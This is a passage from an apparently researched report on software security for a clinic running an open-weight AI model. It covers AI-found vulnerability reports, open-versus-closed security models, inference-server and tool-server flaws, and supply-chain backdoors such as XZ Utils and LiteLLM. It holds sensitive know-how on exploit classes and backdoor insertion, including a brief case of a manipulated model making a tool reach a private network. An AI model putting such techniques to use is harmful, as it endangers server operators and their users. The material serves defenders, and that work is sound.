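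Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has used the ledger to test Anthropic's claims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that in early November he counted 1,654 duplicate entries, 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn, and only 217 marked as fixed. The dashboard gave 629 fixes for the same date. The two records may count different things, but Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* had noted a similar mismatch in June, when the ledger showed 27 fixed findings and the dashboard announcement mentioned 88 published advisories. In November, Anthropic corrected some of its figures by removing duplicates from its totals, and three of the totals fell below their October values.

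### Reports that come with a fix

A pilot by GitHub and its parent company Microsoft put more human work into each report. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, say the pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. According to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security staff removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a solution. They spent about two days on each project. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of the fixes had reached a release that users could install.

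Other searches allow some comparison. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes a search of the Linux kernel by the same Microsoft researchers, and the security company Trail of Bits publishes figures for its own work on 70 codebases.

| Search | Reports | Fixes | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Trail of Bits, August | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
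| GitHub and Microsoft pilot, 15 November | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| Microsoft, Linux kernel, 11 November | 59 | 38 | 64% |

The small searches have much higher shares. Careful checking and suggested repairs probably help, but these projects also differ in other ways. For example, all six projects in the pilot receive money from a GitHub security fund, and a team can handle 16 reports more easily than several hundred. It is also unclear whether the method could expand. At two working days per project, the same researchers would need more than five years to cover the 680 projects in Anthropic's list.

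### The maintainers' workload

The OpenSSL project reported in Infosecurity Magazine that it received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and as many as 70 a month in 2026. Of the slightly more than 400 vulnerability reports that arrived over twelve months, 43 led to a published CVE. The rest still needed an expert's attention, and it is often harder to establish that a flaw is not exploitable than to confirm that it is.

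A maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick, who took part in the GitHub pilot, said that just reading and understanding a report usually took 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, one person would need five to ten working weeks to get through 400 reports before any repair began.

AI has caused a particular problem for projects that pay for bug reports, because people can use it to submit large numbers of them in the hope of a reward. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) reports that curl ended its rewards in late January 2026. Curl left the reporting platform HackerOne at the same time, but heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* says that it later returned because HackerOne handled reports better than GitHub did. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) quotes Google's demand in March for higher-quality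 evidence, such as a reproduction of the fault with its fuzzing service. Then, on 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source reward programme, saying that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid. It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

Companies still offer some rewards for reporting flaws. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that Google cut some payments for flaws in its Chrome browser but expected its total payouts to exceed the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025. Ending rewards would remove a reason for the finder of a serious flaw to report it rather than sell it.

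Curl's experience suggests that bad reports are only part of the problem. Stenberg says that reports of invented vulnerabilities have almost disappeared since spring 2026, and that the harder problem is now the large volume of mostly accurate reports. The invented reports may have declined because the end of the rewards drove away careless reporters, or because the models improved. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July, and found the break such a relief that they would consider another.

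From 26 October, the curl project made all but the most serious reports public, hoping outsiders would help assess and repair the flaws. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them, but the project has decided that for minor flaws it needs help more than secrecy.

AI can write both reports and patches, but its patches are not yet reliable enough to remove the bottleneck. TechRadar describes a test by researchers at the security company 1Password in which about half of the AI-written patches left at least one way of exploiting the flaw. Another fifth fixed the flaw but changed how the program behaved. Only about a quarter looked clean, and some of those were fragile. The models did much better when the researchers gave them proper background information, which often has to come from a maintainer.

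### From the release to the clinic's machines

A published fix protects only the users who install it, and others may not know they need it. Many programs contain their own copy of a shared library. Stenberg describes a call from a large US power infrastructure company whose scanner had found an outdated copy of curl's library on a Windows machine. The company asked the curl project to update it, but the project could not, because another application had installed the file and only whoever had built that copy could safely replace it.

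The clinic could easily be in the same position. Its harness and server may contain several copies of one library, each at a different version, and a new release of the library does not update any of them. The clinic needs an inventory of the components inside its containers, and a record of how many days after each security release it installs the update.

Because its harness and server are open source, the clinic does not have to wait for the next release to apply a public fix. But few clinics have engineers who could safely apply one to a large inference server.

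### Anderson's symmetry argument

Publishing source code makes flaws easier for both attackers and defenders to find. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson argued that, under fairly general conditions, these two effects cancel out. He began with a reliability-growth model, which describes how a program fails less often as testers find and remove its flaws.

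Suppose that testers find flaw *i* at a rate of *rᵢ* per hour of testing, and remove it as soon as they find it. The probability that it survives *t* hours is e^(−*rᵢt*). The rate at which the next hour of testing reveals a flaw is the sum over all the flaws:

Σ *rᵢ* e^(−*rᵢt*)

A large program has flaws of every degree of difficulty. Suppose that it has about as many flaws that take 10 to 100 hours to find as flaws that take 100 to 1,000 hours, and so on up the scale. After *t* hours, the testers have removed nearly all the flaws that are much easier than average to find in that time, and the much harder ones rarely appear. Most new discoveries are flaws that take roughly *t* hours to find. There are about equally many of these whatever *t* is, and each contributes roughly 1/*t* to the sum. The total is therefore about:

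*K*/*t*

Here *K* is a constant that depends on how many flaws there are at each level of difficulty. Doubling the amount of testing halves the rate of discovery. An attacker searches among the same remaining flaws, so the attacker also finds them at a rate of *K*/*t* per hour of work.

Now suppose that access to the source makes every hour of searching λ times as productive. The defenders' *t* hours are then worth λ*t* of the old hours, which reduces the rate to *K*/λ*t*. But the attacker also gets through λ old hours' worth of searching in each hour, so the attacker's rate is:

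λ × *K*/λ*t* = *K*/*t*

If *K* is 50 and the defenders have tested for 1,000 hours, an attacker finds a flaw about every 20 hours, whether the source is open or closed.

Anderson's model is useful because it helps to identify what would favour open or closed systems. He did not claim that the two are always equally secure.

### What breaks the symmetry

Publishing a program's source helps both attackers and defenders, and the effects cancel only if it helps both equally. But a company's own staff can read the source either way. Suppose that staff test a program for 1,000 hours and friendly outsiders for 9,000, and that having the source makes an hour of testing ten times as productive. While the code is closed, the outsiders' work is equivalent to only 900 hours of testing with the source, which brings the total to 1,900. An attacker, also slowed tenfold, finds flaws at a rate of *K*/19,000.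 After publication, the total is 10,000 hours and the attacker's rate is *K*/10,000, almost twice as high. Publication would have to attract another 9,000 hours of outside testing to bring the rate back down to *K*/19,000.

AI-run searches can supply many such hours, but Anderson's model assumes that testers remove every flaw they find. Reporting a flaw without fixing it does not reduce what attackers can find. If AI makes searching ten times as productive for everyone but maintainers can repair no more than before, only attackers gain. The lack of repairs is probably the most important departure from Anderson's assumptions, since 88 per cent of Anthropic's reports still have no known fix.

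It also matters who finds a flaw first. If defenders and attackers are equally skilled, but defenders spend nine times as many hours searching, defenders have a 90 per cent chance of finding any given flaw first. Their chance of finding all of ten flaws first is only 35 per cent. A maker can improve these odds by searching its code before publishing it, because attackers then start later and have fewer flaws to find.

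A fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, because anyone can compare the code before and after the change. In an open project, the change is often public before the release. Stenberg has noticed that as soon as curl announces vulnerabilities and their fixes, many researchers use AI to look for similar mistakes in nearby code. Attackers can do the same. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so embargoes protect users less and projects need to release fixes faster.

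If such an attack takes hours or even a week to develop, the usual 45 days between a patch and full disclosure protects users much less than it appears to. Embargoes can also fail before there is any fix for attackers to study. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that details of two serious flaws found by the security firm Calif, one in PHP and one in Java, leaked before their planned disclosure in October and November. The Java developers published fixes on the afternoon Calif announced the leak, but every operator still had to replace the software wherever it ran.

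So far there is little sign that attackers are using most of the vulnerabilities found with AI. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with AI assistance, or 1.3 per cent, which is roughly the rate for all vulnerabilities. This is somewhat reassuring about the flaws that defenders disclose, but it provides little information about flaws that attackers find with AI and keep secret, or about how soon attacks on the 14 followed the fixes.

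### Closed programs and AI

Even when a program's source code is secret, specialists have long been able to reconstruct some of its logic from the compiled version that customers receive, which is made of instructions for the processor. They can also compare the compiled versions before and after an update to see what the supplier has repaired. Secrecy has protected closed software mainly by making this work slow and expensive. AI systems can also read and explain compiled code, which reduces the cost.

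In Anderson's model this means a smaller λ, because having the source makes less difference to an attacker who can manage without it. The table gives the attacker's discovery rate with open source as a multiple of the rate with closed source, on the assumption that publication attracts no extra testers.

| How much the source speeds up a search (λ) | 1,000 staff hours and 9,000 outside hours | 1,000 staff hours only |
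|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.9 | 10 |
| 5 times | 1.4 | 5 |
| 2 times | 1.1 | 2 |
| No difference | 1.0 | 1 |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has established what λ is for current AI systems. It probably varies widely between programs. Secrecy is also more effective for a service that never gives customers the program, because an attacker has no compiled version to study.

As secrecy loses value, the ability to fix flaws matters more, and large closed suppliers may have an advantage in this. Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its March 2026 monthly update and 966 in September's, according to TechRadar. But open-source projects with paid staff can also work quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. The small packages in the clinic's stack are as exposed to AI-assisted searches for flaws as Firefox is, but often have only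 one or two people to fix them.

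## Flaws found in the software that runs AI models

Researchers have now examined inference servers and agent tools closely enough to know their common flaws. Some are security flaws, which let an attacker run code on the server, read other users' data or stop the service. These affect the clinic's first claim, that its software has no easily found vulnerabilities. Others are fidelity flaws, which make a model behave differently than it did in testing, often without any error message. These affect the claim that the model answering is the one the clinic tested.

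### Model files that can run code

The clinic receives its model as a file. For years developers commonly saved models with pickle, Python's built-in way of turning objects in memory into bytes and back. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these instructions can call functions. This lets Python restore almost any object, but it also means that loading an untrusted file can run malicious code with all the permissions of the program that opened it. The model may still work normally afterwards, so testing its answers would not reveal the malicious code. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a February 2024 disclosure that about a hundred models on Hugging Face contained malicious code that ran when the models were loaded.

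Hugging Face's safetensors format removes this danger by storing only data, with no instructions to carry out. The file begins with a header that lists each tensor (an array of numbers) with its name, shape, number type and position. The numbers follow the header. A program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. An attacker would have to find a bug in the code that reads the file, and that code is short and has had a commissioned audit.

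PyTorch also has a restricted loading mode for pickle files, which is meant to rebuild only tensors and other simple data. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package*, a list of known flaws in the inference server vLLM, includes an early report that vLLM did not use this mode when loading downloaded models. vLLM's maintainers switched it on, but in PyTorch versions before 2.6.0 the mode itself had a flaw that still let a malicious model run code.

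Another flaw on the list involved the configuration files that come with models. For one type of model, vLLM would fetch and run Python code that the configuration named, even if the operator had forbidden this. Safetensors doesn't protect against this flaw, because it is only a format for the weights. The clinic should accept weights only in the Safetensors format, and should also prefer a model that needs no code of its own.

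### A check that PyTorch dropped and vLLM needed

One vLLM flaw involved two projects, neither of which looked faulty by itself. vLLM lets a client send a prompt as embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model first converts text into. The client packs them into a tensor, and vLLM unpacks it with PyTorch. The tensor may be sparse, meaning that it stores only the nonzero values and their positions. vLLM then expands it by writing each value at its stated position in a full array.

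If a stated position lies outside the array, the program overwrites memory used for something else. PyTorch used to check for this, but version 2.8.0 turned the check off by default, and vLLM did not turn it back on. *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, reports that any user with access to that part of the server could crash the server and perhaps run code on it. The entry rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity. AXION Security Research, an outside team, found the flaw, which affected vLLM 0.10.2 and 0.11.0.

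The flaw was visible only to a reader who knew both vLLM and PyTorch. vLLM used the restricted loading mode and checked the type of the result, while PyTorch had a check that any program could request. Cesarano and Monperrus describe undeclared couplings between AI components that no version-management tool enforces, such as the one between a prompt and the output format it has to match. Their description also fits this case, because a dependency list can record which version of PyTorch vLLM needs, but not that vLLM needs PyTorch to check positions.

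The repair had the same weakness. vLLM turned the check on while it loaded each tensor, but PyTorch 2.11.0 uses a single setting for the whole program. According to a later report listed by GitLab, when the server loads two tensors at once, the first to finish can turn the check off while the second is still loading.

Other entries on the list also involve more than one component. An address filter failed because two libraries interpreted a backslash differently. An attacker could bypass the server's access key because of how a web framework trusted the web server beneath it. The security firm X41 found this flaw when it audited the source code. Outsiders could find all of these flaws because the source of every component was public. But the clinic could collect a separate, clean inspection record for each package and still miss them.

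### ShadowMQ

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security, which sells tools for monitoring running software, found that parts of Meta's Llama Stack exchanged messages through the networking library ZeroMQ, using a function that passed incoming data to pickle, a Python module that can run code while loading data. The software didn't check who sent the messages, so anyone who could reach the network port could run code on the server.

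The researchers then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* explains that developers had copied files between projects, sometimes line for line. The affected SGLang file began with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed code from both projects.

Each project had to make its own repair. Meta replaced pickle with a plain data format in October 2024. NVIDIA and vLLM followed in May 2025, and Modular in June. When Oligo published its findings in November 2025 (The Hacker News, *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs*, 2025), more than a year after Meta's repair, Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable and SGLang's repairs were incomplete.

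Openness helped to spread this flaw, since open-source licences allow developers to reuse each other's code. Several teams kept the dangerous line when they reused code, perhaps because each assumed that the previous team had checked it. In terms of Linus's law, they were not independent readers. But public code also allowed one group of researchers to search for the same pattern across projects. A closed inference server may contain the same lines, but nobody outside the company could search for them. Oligo's examples are all projects with public code, so they can't show whether openness does more to spread such flaws or to help people find them.

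Similar faults also arise without copying. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, Peking University, 2025) classified 929 bugs from five open inference servers. Both the symptoms and the causes correlated across the servers, with coefficients above 0.5, even though the servers differ in design. A flaw in one server is therefore a good hint about where to look in the others.

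### The vLLM advisories

GitLab's list has one advisory for 2024, 18 for 2025 and 37 for 2026 up to 23 October. Like other counts of reported flaws, these don't show whether the program is getting less secure. The yearly totals are also rough, because GitLab lists the prompt-embedding flaw under 2025 whereas OSV published its entry in July 2026, and two of the 2026 entries seem to describe the same flaw.

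The kinds of flaws in the entries have changed more clearly. Eight of the 18 entries for 2025 describe ways to run code on the server, mostly through pickle. Only one of the 37 for 2026 does so directly, and more than half describe requests that crash the server or exhaust its memory or processors. At least six of the 2026 entries describe places that an earlier repair had missed. For example, a limit on the length of audio files protected the transcription service but not the chat service, which used the same decoder. Outsiders can find such gaps by reading published repairs.

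An arithmetic error in one GPU routine would worry the clinic most, although it is one of the less dramatic flaws. An inference server handles several requests in a batch, and the error could copy part or all of one user's answer into another user's. A doctor could receive text about somebody else's patient even though nobody had attacked the server and no data had gone to an unapproved address. The clinic's claim about patient data would still be true, so the clinic also needs a claim that the server keeps users' answers separate.

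### Tool servers for agents

The clinic's harness might fetch records through a tool server, a program that carries out the actions a model requests. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 14 of 24 flaws in these servers were critical, and suggests that the servers' privileged access to files and databases may explain the severity.

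In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) ran static analysis on 222 open-source MCP servers written in Python, each with more than 100 stars on GitHub. Their tools flagged at least one weakness in 191 servers, or 86 per cent. Of the 15,962 alerts, 46 per cent concerned code that apparently fails to check who is making a request or what they are allowed to do. But an alert marks a suspicious pattern, which may not be an actual flaw. A missing identity check may be serious in a server on the public internet but harmless in one that only one person's computer can reach.

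Confirmed flaws are fewer but easier to interpret. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 53 from 45 open-source servers. In 81 per cent of these flaws, untrusted input reached a sensitive operation without adequate checks. One server's tool for converting web pages into plain documents checked only that the address wasn't empty. Someone who manipulated the model could make the tool request pages from the server's private network. A fix blocked private addresses, but a user pointed out that the new check was easy to bypass. An outside reader can find this kind of flaw by following the input through the code.

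In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 live MCP servers on the internet in July 2026, because the code does not show how an operator has set up a server. The tests identified 68 reportable vulnerabilities. Of the servers tested, 91.8 per cent did not use OAuth, a common authorisation standard that MCP leaves optional. Some of those servers may have other protection or offer only public information. Most of the 68 findings were still under embargo when Padilla published, so outsiders could not check them.

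These results also go out of date quickly. In Padilla's data, 41.6 per cent of the servers found in one scan had disappeared three days later.

### How the server can change a model's answers

At each step of an answer, the server puts the conversation into the format the model learned in training, computes a score for every possible next token and selects one. A fault in any of these operations can change the answer even if the weights are correct.

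Rounding alone can change which token a model chooses. Many servers calculate in bf16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. If two tokens score 20.03 and 20.05, both scores are rounded to 20 and the difference is lost. A server that keeps more digits would choose the second token. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different choice can alter the rest of the text.

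Users notice when a server crashes, but more than 35 per cent of the bugs that Liu and colleagues classified had symptoms other than a crash, including wrong output and internal errors that the server didn't detect. One of the vLLM advisories describes a fault of this kind, in which the server ignored the rotation recorded in a photograph, so a model could receive the picture sideways while a person saw it upright.

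### Three faults at Anthropic

The developer of a closed model has published an unusually detailed account of fidelity flaws. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made Claude's answers worse:

| Fault | What it did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs | From 5 August; repair began on 4 September and finished on 18 September |
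| Wrong server configuration | Occasionally made unlikely tokens probable, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler fault | Sometimes excluded the most probable token | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5, and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing error at first affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16 per cent. Later messages in a conversation usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

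The compiler fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable token. Parts of the calculation ran at different precision and gave different results for which token had the highest score. Engineers added a workaround, then fixed the precision problem in August 2025 and removed the workaround. This exposed a second fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the highest scores. The method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the fault could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were running.

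Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial releases did not catch the faults. The company says that its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. This is plausible because if a model normally answers 80 per cent of 500 benchmark questions correctly, chance alone gives its score a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. A fault that ruined 0.8 per cent of the answers would lower the score by less than one point. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

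Publishing the code would probably not have prevented much of this. A reader might have spotted the faulty routing rule, but only production data could show how many requests it affected. The Thai characters came from the configuration of live servers, which published source code does not normally include. An outsider with the right chips could in principle have reproduced the compiler fault, but only by trying the right batch size and configuration. Anthropic's engineers could read all of their own code, but they began investigating because users complained.

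### One model on different hosts

Anyone may host an open-weight model, so customers can get the same weights through many different servers. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the open-weight model Kimi K2, publishes a test that compares other hosts with its own service. The test gives the model about 4,000 requests and records when it calls a tool and whether the call has the right form. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* tells how an outside developer ran it on vLLM:

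| Where Kimi K2 ran | Tool calls | Valid tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service | 1,286 | 1,286 |
| Moonshot's "Turbo" service | 1,301 | 1,301 |
| vLLM before repairs | 248 | 218 |
| vLLM after repairs | 1,325 | 1,007 |

The number of valid tool calls differs by about 1 per cent between Moonshot's two services, but vLLM at first produced only a sixth as many. The main cause was the chat template, the rule that turns a conversation into the exact text a model receives. That text should end with a marker that opens the model's turn. As a security precaution, vLLM passes a template only the options the template declares, and Kimi's template accepted the option for this marker without declaring it. vLLM therefore left the marker out without warning, and the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool.

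There were two smaller causes. vLLM converted empty messages into a data structure, which the template then pasted into the prompt as text. It also discarded otherwise valid tool calls whose identifiers had a slightly unusual form.

The developer could trace these faults because the template and the server were public. The developer also needed the official results to see that something was wrong, experiments with hand-built prompts to find where, and Moonshot's staff to supply part of the explanation. Moonshot's service corrects the identifiers in earlier messages before the model sees them, and it has a component that stops the model from calling tools the request did not offer. vLLM had no such component, and after the repairs 318 calls were still invalid, including some to tools that were not offered. The model's weights are open, but some of the behaviour that customers see on Moonshot's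 service comes from surrounding software that vLLM lacked.

Other hosts have had similar trouble. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that differences between Moonshot's service and others are widespread, and that many odd benchmark scores came from wrong decoding settings, which control how the server selects tokens. Moonshot sells access to its service, so it benefits when competitors look unreliable, but anyone can repeat the published tests.

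Hosts of models other than Kimi also differ. *DiFR* (2025) compares five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with a bf16 reference on 2,000 prompts and finds that some diverged much more than others. A large divergence indicates different settings, but not necessarily worse answers. Customers may have trouble finding out which settings a host uses. *Silent Updates* (2026) assesses seven hosts and finds that the main things they don't fully disclose are quantization and changes to the underlying model.

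The clinic runs its own server, so it can see and fix most of these settings, but it still has to check what the server loads. According to another vLLM advisory, when operators specified an exact, reviewed version of a model, the server still took some of the accompanying code or settings from the default version.

The clinic should use invented patients to test the model on the same server version and settings that its doctors will use, and compare the results with those from the developer's own service. Some of the test letters should be long, because Moonshot found that short tests can miss damage from quantization. Moonshot's full set of tests takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. The clinic needs a much shorter set that it can run before every update, since a security fix to the server can also change what the model writes.

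## From source code to the program that is installed

The clinic's second claim is that the software it runs is the published software. Reviewers read source files, but the clinic installs packages that somebody else built from those files. A package can contain code that appears nowhere in the public source, and even a perfect review of the source would miss that code. The clinic needs evidence that its packages were built from the published source. It also needs proof, obtained by other methods, that its rented machines run those packages.

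### The path and its checks

Developers keep the source in a repository, usually on GitHub. Each saved state of the repository is a commit, and Git identifies it by a hash of its contents, so two people with the same commit hash have the same code. Projects label their releases with tags such as "v1.5.2". Anyone with a maintainer's access can move a tag to a different commit, so a reviewer should record the commit hash.

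A build also pulls in the program's dependencies. By default, Python's installer fetches the newest version of a package that fits the project's requirements, so the same command can install different code on different days. A lock file prevents this by pinning every dependency to one version and recording each package file's hash.

A build machine then turns source and dependencies into a package. Many projects use a hosted one from a service such as GitHub Actions. This step can be checked using a build record, also called provenance or an attestation, which is a signed statement of which repository, commit and build instructions produced a file with a given hash. The in-toto standard defines a common format for these records, and the SLSA framework grades the builds they describe. SLSA (2026) requires isolation at Level 3 but not at Level 2. Isolation means that one build cannot influence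 another and that the build steps cannot reach the credentials used to sign the record.

Maintainers publish the package through a registry, which for Python is PyPI. A signature lets users check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. Signing used to require a secret key that maintainers had to protect for years. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) describes PyPI's newer scheme, which ties the signature to a project's publishing identity, such as a particular GitHub workflow. The signatures go into a transparency log, a public record that nobody can change without being detected. Few projects use the scheme or its equivalents so far. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, found such records for 2.0 to 6.6 per cent of packages, depending on the registry.

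At installation, the clinic's machine computes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the lock file. A match means that the clinic has the file it chose earlier. The signature identifies the publisher, and the build record identifies the build. A package can pass all these checks and still contain something that is not in the source, so someone has to rebuild it from the source to rule that out.

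### Rebuilding a program

A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and instructions always give a bit-identical file. Suppose that the clinic's contractor and another hospital each build the agent harness from the same commit on their own machines, then compare their hashes with that of the package on PyPI. The hashes here are shortened and invented:

| Contractor | Hospital | PyPI | What follows |
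|---|---|---|---|
| a41f | a41f | a41f | The package matches the source |
| a41f | a41f | 7c09 | The publisher used other source, tools or instructions, or someone tampered with the package |
| a41f | d2e8 | 7c09 | The build is not reproducible, so the comparison settles nothing |

If an attacker alters only the publisher's build, the result is the middle row. To produce the top row, the attacker would have to alter all three builds in the same way. Even the top row shows only that the package matches its source, so it would not reveal a malicious change in the commit, which every build would reproduce.

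Builds that no one has tampered with often end up in the bottom row for trivial reasons. A package may record the time of the build, the name of the build folder, or its files in whatever order the disk returned them. Developers can remove most of this variation, for instance by giving every file the date of the commit.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

The contractor and the hospital probably use the same compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the processor. This matters because a compiler can insert a backdoor that does not appear in a program's source code, as Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

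Ken Thompson described a compiler with two hidden alterations. When it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a password that only the attacker knows. When it compiles its own source code, it adds both alterations to the new compiler. Once this compiler exists, the attacker can delete every trace of the alterations from the source. Building a new compiler from the clean source requires the old compiler, which adds the alterations again. The login program still has a backdoor, even though its source and the compiler's source are both clean. Two honest parties who rebuild the login program with this compiler will get matching hashes.

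David A. Wheeler's reply, published in 2005, uses a second, independently developed compiler. The tester first compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The result has different bytes from the suspect, because the two compilers translate differently, but it should do the same job. The tester then uses this result to compile the suspect's source again. If the suspect was compiled from that source without alteration, the final program should be identical to it, bit for bit. A hidden alteration in the suspect would be missing from the final program.

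Wheeler's method, called diverse double-compiling, works only if the compiler's output is reproducible and the second compiler doesn't contain the same backdoor. The second compiler may have other faults, and it can be slow because the tester needs it only once. The tester still has to trust the second compiler, but an attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in compatible ways to go undetected.

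Most Python code needs no compiler of this kind, but a build tool assembles the package and could insert code in the same way. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) argues that users depend less on any single build tool if they can confirm that a different one produces an equivalent package.

### XZ Utils

Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used the compression library XZ Utils, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). An attacker gained the trust of the library's maintainer, became a co-maintainer, and in early 2024 released versions with a backdoor that could give the attacker control of servers through their remote login service.

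The attack entered between the repository and the build. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) explains that GitHub automatically produces an archive of the exact code for each release, but developers of C programs often make another archive by hand, with slightly modified contents. Linux distributions commonly build from the handmade one. The main part of the backdoor was in the public repository, disguised as test data, but the instruction that activated it was only in the handmade archive.

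A signature did not help, because the attacker was a legitimate maintainer and could sign the archive. A reproducible build would not have helped either if both parties had started from that archive. Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the extra instruction, and building directly from the repository would have left the backdoor inactive, but few distributors did either. In a preliminary analysis of about 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing servers depend on, only 10 used the automatic archive.

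*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes a check on the build machine that would stop the compiling stage from reading test files. The check would have blocked the backdoor even in a build from the handmade archive.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who did not work on XZ, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to the library and published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first malicious release and before the stable versions of the major distributions had adopted it. The slow logins made him suspicious, and public code then let him compare the archive with the repository.

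### Ultralytics

Ultralytics is a widely used Python package for computer vision. In December 2024, attackers published four malicious versions of it in two rounds, which makes the attack a useful test case for signatures and build records.

In the first round, the attackers planted code in a cache, a store of files that GitHub Actions keeps to speed up later builds, and the project's own workflow built that code into two releases. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) confirms that the normal workflow published both, with the project's usual build records. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the first release stayed available for about 12 hours and the second for one.

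Two days later the attackers skipped the build machine and uploaded two more versions to the registry, using an old publishing credential that the project had never revoked. These versions had no build records and no matching activity in the repository. An installer that required a build record would have rejected them, but installers did not yet require one.

Ultralytics' chief executive said that the attack appeared to have bypassed PyPI's signing. According to Socket, a security company, William Woodruff of Trail of Bits replied that the malicious packages had valid attestations. The build record for the first round of packages was accurate, because the project's own workflow had built them from its repository. A build record identifies the machine that built a package, so it will still be accurate if an attacker controls what goes into that machine and makes the package malicious.

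The records still helped the investigators, who could tell from them that the malicious code was either in the repository or had entered during the build. Prevention depends more on how well the build service isolates builds from one another. The isolation that SLSA requires at Level 3 would probably have stopped the first round. In May 2026 attackers exploited the same lack of isolation to compromise TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. SLSA also advises users to accept packages only from the builder they expect, because a package from an attacker's own pipeline could also have a valid record.

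Attackers who steal a signing key don't need access to the build machine. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, reported in June 2026 that an attack on a JavaScript library called Axios had reached a developer tool at OpenAI. It said the attack could have let the attackers misuse the certificate that verifies OpenAI's software on Apple computers. A malicious program signed with that certificate would have looked like OpenAI's own.

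### LiteLLM

The attack on LiteLLM, the package that passes requests to AI models, began with Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had compromised. LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy without pinning its version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, give two further causes in *Security Townhall Updates*: all the steps of the pipeline shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The scanner could therefore read credentials it did not need.

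The attackers used these to publish two malicious versions on 24 March 2026. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that initial evidence suggests they uploaded the versions directly to PyPI, bypassing the official pipeline. The malicious code was never in the repository, so someone reading the source would not have found it.

LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. The longer time fits the download count better, because at the package's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would account for only about 68,000.

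PyPI estimates from the same numbers that 40 to 50 per cent of installations were unpinned and took the latest version. Lock files protected the others, including everyone who used LiteLLM's official container image. But anyone who created or updated a lock file during those two and a half hours could have recorded the hash of the malicious version as the correct one.

According to the security company Trend Micro, a bug in the malware started endless copies of a process and crashed the machines it ran on. These crashes, rather than a signature or rebuild check, exposed the attack, and more careful attackers might have gone unnoticed for longer. Callum McMahon, one of the people who reported the package to PyPI, had used Claude to confirm that it was malicious (Willison, 2026).

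| Check | XZ Utils | Ultralytics, first round | Ultralytics, second round | LiteLLM |
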